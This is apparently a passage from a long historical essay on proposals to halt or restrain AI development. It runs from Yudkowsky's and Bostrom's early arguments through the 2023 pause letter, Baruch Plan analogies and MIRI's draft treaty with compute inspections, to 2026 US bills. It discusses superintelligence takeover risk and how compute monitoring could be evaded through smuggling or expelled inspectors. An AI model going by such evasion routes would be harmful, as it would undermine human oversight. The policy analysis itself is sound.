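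Yudkowsky recommended "selective support" instead of regulation or relinquishment. This means picking the technology one would like to see first and speeding it up. A ban does nothing until its supporters have enough political power to pass it, whereas each extra donor or researcher helps a favoured project at once. This advantage is real, but the recommendation also suited the Singularity Institute, which had launched its own Friendly AI project and was looking for support. Such a project's discoveries about building AI might also help less careful developers.

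### Bostrom on the order of technologies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted to slow some technologies and speed up others, an approach he called differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). He had presented an early version of the paper to Foresight's members in April 2001, and he thanked Joy for discussions about it.

Bostrom agreed that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, provided that the world has many independent powers and fairly little surveillance, and that the technology needs neither rare materials nor large plants. Imperfect enforcement may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does only a little damage, but a single breach involving nanobots that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal.

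People could still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps their order. In biology, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. Like Yudkowsky, he wanted superintelligence early, since it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and a working defence against them. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway.

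Bostrom still thought governments could act, however. He imagined a laboratory building the first assembler when dangerous replicators were much easier to make than defences and other laboratories were close behind. He thought governments should then limit the use of assemblers for a time and monitor everyone thoroughly. If a country refused to join and could not be persuaded, the others should use force, even if it had not attacked anybody. This is a harsher version of Baruch's demand for certain punishment, and it has the same weakness against a great power. But it shows that Bostrom considered a temporary halt possible if enough powerful states were frightened enough to fight for it.

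It is hard to say which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. Both writers wanted to hurry superintelligence, mainly because it could help deal with the dangers of nanotechnology. If AI turned out to be the nearer danger, the same reasoning would favour slowing AI and speeding up safety research.

### Hibbard on politics

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the Singularity Institute had made a fundamental error by leaving out politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that corporations and governments would pay for the most powerful AIs and would therefore decide what those AIs valued. Corporations would give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments would choose political and military power. Researchers with better intentions might have the crucial ideas, but they would publish them or sell them to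 wealthy organisations, or a government would seize the ideas and forbid publication, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s.

Hibbard expected the most dangerous AIs to run on computers that cost $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He therefore wanted a strong public movement to press for regulation, and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, much as governments already restrain companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers. He supplied a draft of an enforceable regulation when the institute asked for one.

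Hibbard was not asking for a halt, but his point about money is also an answer to Yudkowsky's argument about a lone hacker. An agency can find a $5 billion computer much more easily than it can search every basement. Companies have built the leading AI systems in enormous computing centres, as Hibbard expected. Yudkowsky might reply that an AI that needs such a centre one year will run on a much cheaper machine some years later, so an agency that watched only the largest computers would miss it. Hibbard's regulation would have worked best on the first powerful AIs, which in Yudkowsky's view matter most.

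Hibbard and Yudkowsky both noticed that the theory of Friendly AI lacked precise standards. Hibbard complained that the institute's guidelines did not rigorously define words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken", which would let a wealthy organisation define them to suit itself. Yudkowsky thought that no checklist could capture Friendliness, so nobody should try to put one into law. But without exact standards for developers, it is also hard to see how colleagues and donors would apply the informal pressure he preferred, except by trusting their own judgment of the people involved.

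Hibbard also accused the institute's supporters of contempt for democracy and the general public. Yudkowsky did expect Congress to pass unworkable rules, and wrote that he would like legislators to understand the theory before making plans that relied on it. Legislators might well have written bad rules in 2001, but that does not explain why the public, who would share the risk, should have had no say in whether a small group went ahead.

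### Goertzel's steward

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Ben Goertzel (2004), who was building an AI system called Novamente, considered several ways to keep people from destroying themselves with advanced technology. He thought giving up the technology, as Joy had suggested, was highly unlikely. Like Drexler, he expected each small step to bring benefits that most people would want, and he thought the few who refused them would not change the outcome. He thought a halt was more likely to come from violent opponents of technology wrecking civilisation than from humanity choosing to stop.

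He did describe a way to stop, but it involved first building an AI, which he called "AI Big Brother" or the Singularity Steward. It would be somewhat cleverer than people but would not try to improve itself. Its job would be to keep human life much as it is. It would study huge amounts of surveillance data, and perhaps scan people's brains, to find anyone working on dangerous technology. Selected scientists would continue research very slowly alongside it, and nobody could go further without the consent of the vast majority of humanity.

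Vernor Vinge had worried that inspectors would have to keep the technology everyone else had given up, and Goertzel took this idea to its extreme. His steward would solve the problem of the lone hacker by watching everybody. He disliked the idea, and saw that some power bloc would probably build the steward to serve its own interests. He preferred to experiment with simpler AIs as quickly as was safe, tell the public what he and others had learned, and choose the steward only if self-improving AI looked too dangerous. This would make a halt conditional on evidence, but the experiments would themselves bring AI closer, and a group that had spent years on them might find it hard to conclude that it should stop.

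Yudkowsky's plan also relied on an AI to stop other people from building dangerous ones. He thought that if people kept creating new superintelligences, one would eventually be evil, just as anyone who keeps turning over cards will reach the ace of spades. He therefore thought it likely that the first Friendly AI would become a sort of operating system for the solar system and prevent this from happening. He accepted that somebody would have to prevent every defection, but he thought a superintelligence, unlike governments, could do it.

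### How many people must cooperate

Yudkowsky made a more careful case against a halt in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most people in some large body, such as a legislature or the United Nations, to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a few people refuse. Speeding up a good technology is local and slowing a bad one is majoritarian, but halting a technology tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible.

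He acknowledged that majorities sometimes succeed, given decades of work and some luck. But he thought raising $100 million was vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

This improves on the 2001 argument, which treated relinquishment as a single policy that either works or fails. Slowing AI was now a possible aim, though a difficult one. He also said legislation might help if no single AI could do catastrophic damage and most AIs were Friendly. Governments could then require developers to report how they made their systems safe and punish those whose systems did harm, roughly as societies deal with ordinary crime.

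He thought it more likely that the first AI to reach some threshold of ability would decide the future for everyone. Only one project would then have to get Friendliness right, but it would have to do so at the first attempt and before anyone built an AI to a lower standard. His strategy is therefore not really local. The winning project needs nobody's permission, but every less careful rival has to be slower, which the project can't ensure unless somebody slows them down.

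In the same chapter, he shared Joy's doubts about shields against nanotechnology. He argued that defence usually takes more sophisticated technology than attack, and that people had guns for centuries before bulletproof vests. He took this as another reason to want Friendly AI before nanotechnology.

### McGinnis and government support

In the law journal article *Accelerating AI*, Northwestern University law professor John McGinnis (2010) cited *Creating Friendly AI* and agreed that relinquishment was infeasible, but he reasoned mainly from rivalry between states. He argued that no nation was likely to give up computing power alone, because it was essential to modern armies. If the United States did so, rogue nations would only have a greater incentive to develop AI.

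He argued that a worldwide agreement would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament and would be far harder to verify. Few groups other than states can build a nuclear bomb, but there are many possible routes to AI, colleges can afford the research, and someone could do it in a garage. For the same reason, he doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

McGinnis was right that a great deal of useful AI research needs little equipment, but governments could forbid the largest systems and still leave small experiments alone. He also went too far in saying that international institutions cannot verify a ban on nuclear weapons. For decades, inspectors have checked most countries' promises not to build them, with some failures.

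He was more convincing about Joy's proposed oath for scientists and engineers. He argued that many scientists would refuse to take it because they did not share Joy's fears, governments would stop others from keeping it, and private industry would offer large rewards for breaking it. Even willing scientists would struggle to keep it, since nobody can easily predict which discovery will lead to a dangerous AI. However, he treated the oath as Joy's main means of enforcement and did not discuss the verification system Joy had also called for.

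McGinnis wanted the government to fund AI research, whereas the Singularity Institute seemed to want it to stay out. He proposed that panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists award grants to projects that would advance AI and include suitable safeguards, as the NIH does for medical research. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. He thought the government knew too little to write rules for Friendly AI, or even to define it well enough to offer a prize.

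However, a small programme for Friendly AI would not have the influence over companies or armies that the NIH had over gene splicing through its grants. McGinnis relied instead on the programme's AIs staying ahead of the others and helping to guard against them. He was also confident that the greatest danger, an AI indifferent to human welfare, was much easier to fix than malice because programmers could make an AI weigh human values, though developers still cannot do this reliably.

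### Why Yudkowsky did not say "Stop"

Yudkowsky had lost his confidence in going ahead by the end of 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled realising that the AI he had proposed to build in 1997 would have been fatal, so far as the proposal made sense at all. He had noticed the problem of Friendliness by 2001 but had still not said "Stop".

He partly blamed professional pride. AI researchers respected people who were writing code or ready to start, and anyone who admitted they didn't know how to do so immediately lost status. But the main reason, he wrote, was that he had not grasped at a gut level that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He compared his younger self to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt.

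This undermines much of what Yudkowsky had argued in 2001, when he compared a careful project with a careless one and trusted the brightest researchers to have the most advanced projects. By 2008 he thought that even the best project in the world could kill everyone, because being better than the others would not make it safe. He had also come to doubt the claim, which he had once made himself, that if careful developers delay, others will beat them to it. He now suspected that losing a race felt much more real to people who said this than killing six billion people by their own mistake.

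The change also affects his calculation, which put the risk of going ahead at 20 percent and the risk of trying to halt at 59.4 percent. If the risk of going ahead is above 59.4 percent, trying to halt is safer, even with a 1 percent chance of success. His conclusion depended on going ahead being fairly safe, and he later decided that the course he had planned was not safe at all.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, commented under the essay that working out Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving Friendliness beforehand was unlikely to finish first. Another reader replied that there was no point in building powerful AI sooner without knowing that the result would be good. If both were right, a careful developer could not protect anyone by racing or by stopping alone, and only a halt that also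 bound other developers would help.

In 2008, Yudkowsky meant only that he himself should have stopped and admitted that he was not ready. In his chapter of the same year, he still called a general halt impossible. He came to support a worldwide halt only later.

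## Asilomar and nuclear control in proposals to restrain AI since 2015

Yudkowsky publicly called for a worldwide halt in March 2023, 22 years after arguing against Joy that nobody could bring one about. By then, other people worried about AI had met at Asilomar and then cited the earlier conference there as a precedent for a pause. People also cited the Baruch Plan, some as a model and others as a warning.

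### Principles without a pause

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, held a conference on AI at Asilomar. AI researchers met there with economists, lawyers and philosophers. The institute describes the meeting as a sequel to one in Puerto Rico in 2015. Kurzweil had suggested in 2014 that the 1975 guidelines could be a model for AI, but the 2017 participants wrote something very different.

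The Future of Life Institute's 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) assumed that AI development would continue and did not call for any of it to stop. They said that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and that superintelligence should serve all humanity rather than one state or organisation. The principle closest to Joy's concerns said that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

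The 1975 Asilomar recommendations were more specific than the 2017 Asilomar AI principles. They specified which kind of laboratory and which kind of bacterium a biologist should use to copy monkey DNA. Under the AI principles, self-improving systems needed strict measures, but the principles did not specify the measures or who would decide whether a system counted as self-improving. The biologists' main funder also made their recommendations conditions for grants within 18 months, and nobody did this for AI.

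About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,300 other people endorsed the principles, and a resolution in the California legislature, published by LegiScan, recited all 23. The principles required no one to change what they were doing, which made them easier to sign. But nobody in 2017 could have written detailed containment rules for superintelligence, whereas the biologists of 1975 were regulating experiments they already knew how to do.

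### The call for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute asked for more in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

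This was much closer to what the biologists had done in 1974. It covered only one kind of AI research and set a task to finish before that work resumed.

The institute wrote that society had paused other dangerous technologies, and gave four examples in a footnote: human cloning, changes to human genes that children inherit, gain-of-function research (which gives germs new abilities, such as spreading more easily) and eugenics. Some of these examples support the claim better than others. The American government did pause funding for some gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017. Eugenics was mostly a policy, and several governments sterilised people for decades before they gave it up. A Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, though most of his colleagues opposed this. One such breach does limited harm, a point Yudkowsky had made in 2001 when he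 argued that opponents of cloning could succeed by keeping it rare but opponents of AI could not.

A few days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. The institute's staff wrote that scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA and that the conference had let them prohibit some experiments and design rules for the others. This is roughly right, but the pause came from the 1974 letter and covered only two kinds of experiment, and the conference ended most of the pause.

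A Future of Life Institute newsletter also mentioned the Franck Report and the Szilard petition, in which scientists working on the atomic bomb in 1945 urged limits on its use against Japan. The scientists made these appeals before the bomb was used, but the US government went ahead with the bombing.

Kurzweil and others complained that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague. The institute responded by suggesting a limit on the computation used in training, which most researchers considered a good proxy for a model's power. Others feared that rivals would catch up, and the institute replied that six months was too short for that. This may have been true of other countries, but some companies were only months apart. Six months was also a short time to learn how to make such systems safe. The institute admitted that its wider proposals would take longer, and hoped that a pause would build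 the political will for them.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who had advised on the text. Pranksters added some names, which the institute removed. UNESCO cited the letter when urging governments to adopt its own ethical rules for AI. No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company that July.

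The 1974 moratorium had held for about seven months without enforcement. The biologists who proposed it were giving up experiments they wanted to do themselves, whereas most people who signed the 2023 letter were asking somebody else to stop. The AI companies also had investors and customers to satisfy. The institute believed that the laboratories would like to pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another. If so, appealing to each laboratory was unlikely to work without a way to bind them all.

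In 2025 the institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 134,000 people have since signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The Asilomar organisers had similarly ruled out their most dangerous experiments until better methods existed. But they and a funder could decide when that condition was met, whereas the statement names nobody who could decide this for superintelligence.

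### What two researchers learned from the Baruch Plan

Atomic energy offered another precedent besides the voluntary pause among scientists. Zaidi and Dafoe studied its history, mainly the years 1943 to 1951, to learn what governments might do about a technology that was both dangerous and valuable. They worked largely from histories of the period and grouped their findings into lessons. Their sources were mostly American, and they warned that they had only a single case, whose outcome one large shock could have changed. So they gave less weight to the final failure than to how officials formed beliefs, reacted to news and made plans.

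The idea of international control of nuclear weapons got strikingly far, but much of the support for it was thin. Baruch and his advisers backed a deal only if the United States would not have to compromise much. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the plan that Oppenheimer and the other consultants had written.

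Overconfidence did at least as much harm. General Groves and others thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry to build a bomb quickly. Many officials were so sure of the American lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. A government that expects to stay ahead for many years has little reason to bargain, and by the time it learns it was wrong, it has less to bargain with. This seems to be their most useful finding for AI, where companies and governments are also guessing how far ahead they are.

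Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have saved it. They put most weight on a conflict between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both before the Americans decided whether to go on playing.

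They also found that failure to agree made people consider force. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist for much of his life, wanted the United States to threaten war. The United States did not attack, partly because the public was tired of war, the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and planners did not know where to aim them.

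The table gives the main ways in which Zaidi and Dafoe thought AI differed from the atomic energy of the 1940s.

| | Atomic energy in the 1940s | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Knowledge | Closely guarded, apart from the basic science | International and largely public |
| Economic value | Unclear | Already large, in many industries |
| Evidence of danger | The destruction of two cities | Risks of accidents that are subtle or sound fantastic |
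| Outside checks | Tests are fairly easy to detect and materials fairly easy to control | Harder |
| Value of having more | Levels off once a country is sure it could strike back | No obvious limit |

All of these make AI harder to control, including the last. The superpowers could eventually accept limits on nuclear weapons because each had enough to deter the other, but it is hard to say how much AI would be enough. On the other hand, they thought the great powers of 2021 knew more about one another than those of 1946 and had less directly opposed interests, which would make AI easier to control. That became less reassuring after the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022.

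### Calls for a Baruch Plan for AI

Despite this record, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants a powerful intergovernmental organisation for AI. The coalition started in December 2024, according to *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025). In a later appeal, the coalition's president, Guerreschi, counted ten organisations and more than 40 advisers as members, and described a campaign aimed at about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to lead a treaty with China.

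The coalition has had little money, and its grant request in Guerreschi's *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* raised nothing. In that request, the coalition promised to avoid the failures of 1946 by making treaties in a more effective and inclusive way. More inclusive talks would not have helped in 1946, when ten governments supported the plan but the Soviet Union, whose support mattered most, did not. The campaign for a deal between the two leading powers addresses that problem more directly.

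Other proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957. Its inspectors check plants that nations own, whereas Baruch's authority would have owned or managed the dangerous plants itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported a similar agency for AI in 2023. The draft treaty would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

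Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers a joint project in which countries would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, which is closer to the original Baruch Plan. Baruch's authority would likewise have had a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. A joint project could end a race between nations. It would not be safe if nobody knew how to control what it built, but without rivals, it would have time to find out.

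The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, described in its *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Governments would agree now to pause AI if their safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. They might agree to this more readily than to an immediate halt, since it may never require anything of them. But they would be postponing the argument over whether to pause until one of them had the most to lose. The Baruch Plan had a similar weakness, since somebody had to judge when the controls were working.

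Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes from the Baruch Plan that a single monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement such as the IAEA's. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for international limits on AI, blames the plan's failure on governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty and suggests making this easier for them. ControlAI calls the loss of sovereignty largely symbolic, but under the 1946 plan the Soviet Union would have lost control of its uranium mines. The group also cites the later SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. Those limits covered launchers that each side could count from satellites, so neither had to admit the other's inspectors.

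### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky explained in TIME on 29 March 2023 why he had not signed the letter calling for a pause. He thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none but far too little. He expected that if anyone built an AI much smarter than people by anything like current methods, everyone on Earth would die. He thought people could in principle survive such an AI with enough precision, preparation and scientific insight. In his view, developers had none of these and did not understand the "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers" they were training.

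Another of his reasons was the time that safety work would need. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could well take at least half that long. He also thought they would have to succeed at the first serious attempt, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. He saw no plan for doing so. OpenAI intended to have a future AI work out how to make AI safe, and he thought this alone should make any sensible person panic.

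He also described researchers who feared a catastrophe but kept working because they thought others would go on without them. In 2001 he had treated such competition as a reason to support the most careful project, but now he wanted the rest of humanity to step in and stop everyone at once. He had been encouraged to hear that people outside the industry often said, when they first learned of the danger, that maybe nobody should build such a thing.

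He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the biggest clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

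Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied two days later that he had meant conventional strikes, against a country that might threaten to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He accepted that treaties usually bind only their signatories and that his proposal was extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. That attack delayed one route to a bomb in a country that could not retaliate in kind, so we can learn little from it about attacking a data centre in Russia or China. The American generals of the late 1940s faced a weaker opponent than either and still did not attack.

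In 2008 he had objected that a halt needs practically everyone's consent. He still thought a halt would not be viable if every country had to join voluntarily, but he had added the use of force, which would let a coalition of nuclear powers act without the others' consent. Bostrom had reasoned in much the same way about nanotechnology in 2002.

He also changed how he rated the alternative. His 2001 calculation had favoured going ahead only because he assumed a fairly low risk. If going ahead is almost certain to kill everyone, a halt is worth trying even if it has only a small chance of success. He did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. He called it a last resort and wrote that he had spent 20 years trying to create other options. Readers who put the risk at 10 or 20 percent can accept the rest of his reasoning and still think that his proposal is not worth the danger of nuclear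 war.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the case at greater length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They published a draft treaty on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and noted there that they were not policymakers or experts in international law. Its parties would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. In a milder version of the airstrikes, they would also have to help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent its development in countries that had not signed.

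*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's argument into separate claims and notes that the book argues for the danger much more fully than for the remedy. Justifying the treaty also requires showing that it is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. The criticism is reasonable, since many who accept the danger doubt the treaty.

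Some critics want to know how a halt would end. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which presents a rival proposal, argues that people cannot regulate AI well without knowing what they are aiming for. Other critics fear that a 30-year halt would end with a sudden leap in AI ability, which might be more dangerous than steady progress. Defenders of MIRI's treaty answer that its governing body could change the rules over time, and that governments able to halt AI for decades could also make it resume slowly. The second answer is convincing only if the agreement still holds at the end, when the temptation to break it would be greatest.

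### Who can build advanced AI

In 2001 Yudkowsky had rejected a halt partly because he expected cheaper computers to put AI within almost anyone's reach. A treaty that works by counting chips depends on that prediction being wrong, at least for a while.

So far it has been wrong about the most advanced systems. A handful of companies train them, in data centres that hold tens of thousands of chips or more and use as much electricity as a city. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best AI chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Some people therefore compare AI chips to enriched uranium, since both are essential, hard to make and possible to count. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because they have to be manufactured, while many countries have natural deposits of uranium.

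His prediction was more accurate about everyone who comes after the leaders. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, work that costs $1 million now would cost about $455 in three years.

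These figures cover running a model but not training it. Users don't have to train their own, because several companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are only months behind the leading systems. A government can stop new releases, but it can't recall the copies already on people's computers. Irreversibility was one of the seven differences Joy listed between the new technologies and nuclear weapons.

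Chips can also be smuggled. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, told a US Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips, as PBS News (2026) reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. That smuggling broke one country's rules. If China also enforced a treaty, smugglers would have fewer places to sell, though the chips would be worth more to anyone still willing to buy them.

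If AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, cheaper computing will eventually bring that level within many people's reach, as Yudkowsky feared, though this could take years after the first company reaches it. Today's concentration makes it possible to start a halt, but gives much less assurance that anyone could sustain it for 30 years.

### How a treaty would check computing

If the United States and China signed the treaty MIRI drafted, they would begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI chip. This is harder than defining enriched uranium, because the best graphics cards for desktop computers are within perhaps a factor of ten of the chips in data centres.

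The next task would be to find the chips. New ones come from so few factories that inspectors could record each one as it left. Owners would have to move almost all existing AI chips, including every cluster above a small size, into monitored buildings. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of the commentary on the treaty, expects verification to be straightforward for large data centres, because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. For smaller ones, each government would collect the chips in its own territory while an international agency observed, so a government that wanted to hide a few thousand chips would be helping to run the search for them.

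Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. As MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains, training above one threshold would be monitored and above a higher one forbidden. The amount of computation in a training run is

C = N × s × t,

where N is the number of chips, s the operations each one completes per second and t the time in seconds. Take a limit of 10²⁴ operations and a chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, about what a good data-centre chip of 2023 achieves in training. Then 10,000 chips would reach the limit in under three days, 100 chips in a little over nine months, and 16 chips in about five years. Inspectors could ignore the cluster of 16 for now, but they would have to know about the 100.

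The limit would soon become too high. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, a system that once took 10,000 chips would take about 41 after five years. Governments could lower the limit to match, as Yudkowsky proposed, but inspectors would then have to search for ever smaller clusters, in offices and universities as well as data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a later version of the draft, describes its numbers as best guesses that need more study. It would leave such details to separate agreements, much as each country settles the details of nuclear inspections with the IAEA.

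For this reason the drafters also wanted to restrict research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk drawing on MIRI's work, Scher (2025) admits that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. A new training method may be a few pages of mathematics. The consultants of 1946 wanted to avoid having inspectors follow scientists and students around, but a ban on research would require something close to that.

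Scher compares closing a data centre with dismantling nuclear weapons under the START treaties, when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's work. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed. A data centre that stays open for permitted uses is more like the legal atomic plants of 1946, where an inspector would have had to judge what the owners intended. An inspector at the data centre might need to see the code a customer was running, which could be a company's main asset or a military secret. Zaidi and Dafoe found the same conflict between openness and security in the Baruch Plan.

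Checks may also fail inside a country that has signed in good faith. *Local detours on a narrow path* imagines China joining such a treaty. Chinese regulators follow the rules at first, but they are not independent, and AI laboratories and local officials gradually press them to adjust or sidestep the requirements. Companies in democracies also lobby their regulators, though courts and newspapers make that lobbying easier to expose.

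Finally, a country might expel the inspectors. The consultants of 1946 had counted on a year or more of warning with atomic plants. A country with 100,000 chips of the kind described above could do a training run a hundred times over the limit in about a month. The others could respond by resuming their own work, as the consultants had planned for atomic weapons. But this would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent, and if superintelligence is as dangerous as the treaty's drafters believe, building their own would not protect them. The treaty would therefore depend on the threat of force or sanctions far more than the Acheson-Lilienthal plan did. Rewards for joining, such as supervised computing, might also help.

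### Joy's two conditions

Joy thought nuclear technology had been easier to control because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and other countries could detect a test. AI meets these conditions much more fully at some stages than at others.

| Activity | Can inspectors separate harmless from dangerous uses? | Can outsiders detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | No, the same chips serve both | Yes, few factories can do it |
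| Running a large data centre | Only by examining what the chips do | Yes, from its size, power supply and heat |
| Training a leading model | Poorly, since one model may help with both medicine and weapons | For now, because it needs so many chips |
| Running a downloaded model | No | Hardly at all |
| Research on better methods | Rarely | Hardly at all |

AI development best meets the condition of being detectable where it needs the most computing, which is at present also where companies build the most capable systems. This makes control more feasible than Joy expected in 2000, when he thought a personal computer would be enough to build such systems. The advantage will be temporary if better methods keep reducing the computing needed.

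Harmful uses of AI are hard to separate from beneficial ones. Yudkowsky considered allowing models trained only on problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but said he would drop the exception if it complicated matters at all. The drafters would therefore ban large-scale AI whatever its purpose. An inspector would then only have to measure how much computing someone uses, much as an inspector under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would only have had to find an unauthorised mine. But the world would also give up whatever good the largest models might do, so the ban is closer to broad relinquishment than its supporters suggest when they talk of keeping today's AI.

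### Laws and refusals in 2026

Governments have not agreed to anything like this. In September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin that November on a binding agreement about autonomous weapons. The agreement would cover one use of AI, which the Asilomar principles had also singled out in 2017, and would not restrict the development of more capable systems.

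By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compared them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluations and power to block a model | No binding federal safety standards |
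| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Applies to release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to others, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The power to limit growth in capabilities comes closest to what Joy meant by relinquishment, and the draft containing it had one Republican backer. Approval before release would protect the public from a model that helps people make weapons. It would protect less against the danger that worries Yudkowsky, which could begin while a company is still training or testing the model.

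Anthropic, a leading AI developer, circulated a bill under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. That is a high standard for a danger nobody has seen before. The biologists of 1974 paused because they did not know how large the risk was, and they could have carried on under a rule like this.

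An American law would also bind only companies operating in the United States. Nixon's government gave up biological weapons unilaterally, but it placed little value on them, and few people in Washington value AI so little. A national law could still make a treaty easier, because a government that already monitors its own data centres has less to set up and can show other governments how to do it.

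Some people are not waiting for governments to restrain AI. In October 2026 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged staff who cared about safety to quit. This is close to the personal refusal that Joy recommended and that McGinnis thought too few scientists would accept. Yudkowsky's earlier warning about bans also applies, since the least careful people would be the ones to stay. But experienced researchers are hard to replace, and a company that keeps losing them may slow down or have to explain itself. The biologists of 1974 did not face this choice, because their whole field had stopped the same experiments at the same time.

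Joy seems to have said little in public about restraining AI since 2023. CSGE's *50 Years of Advancements*, the student organisers' announcement of a talk he gave at Berkeley on 50 years of computing, promised some thoughts on managing technology and on the future of AI computing. It also described him as an investor in and unpaid adviser to a company called Nodra.AI. Joy wrote in 2000 of a point at which he would have to stop working on software, and he does not appear to have reached it.
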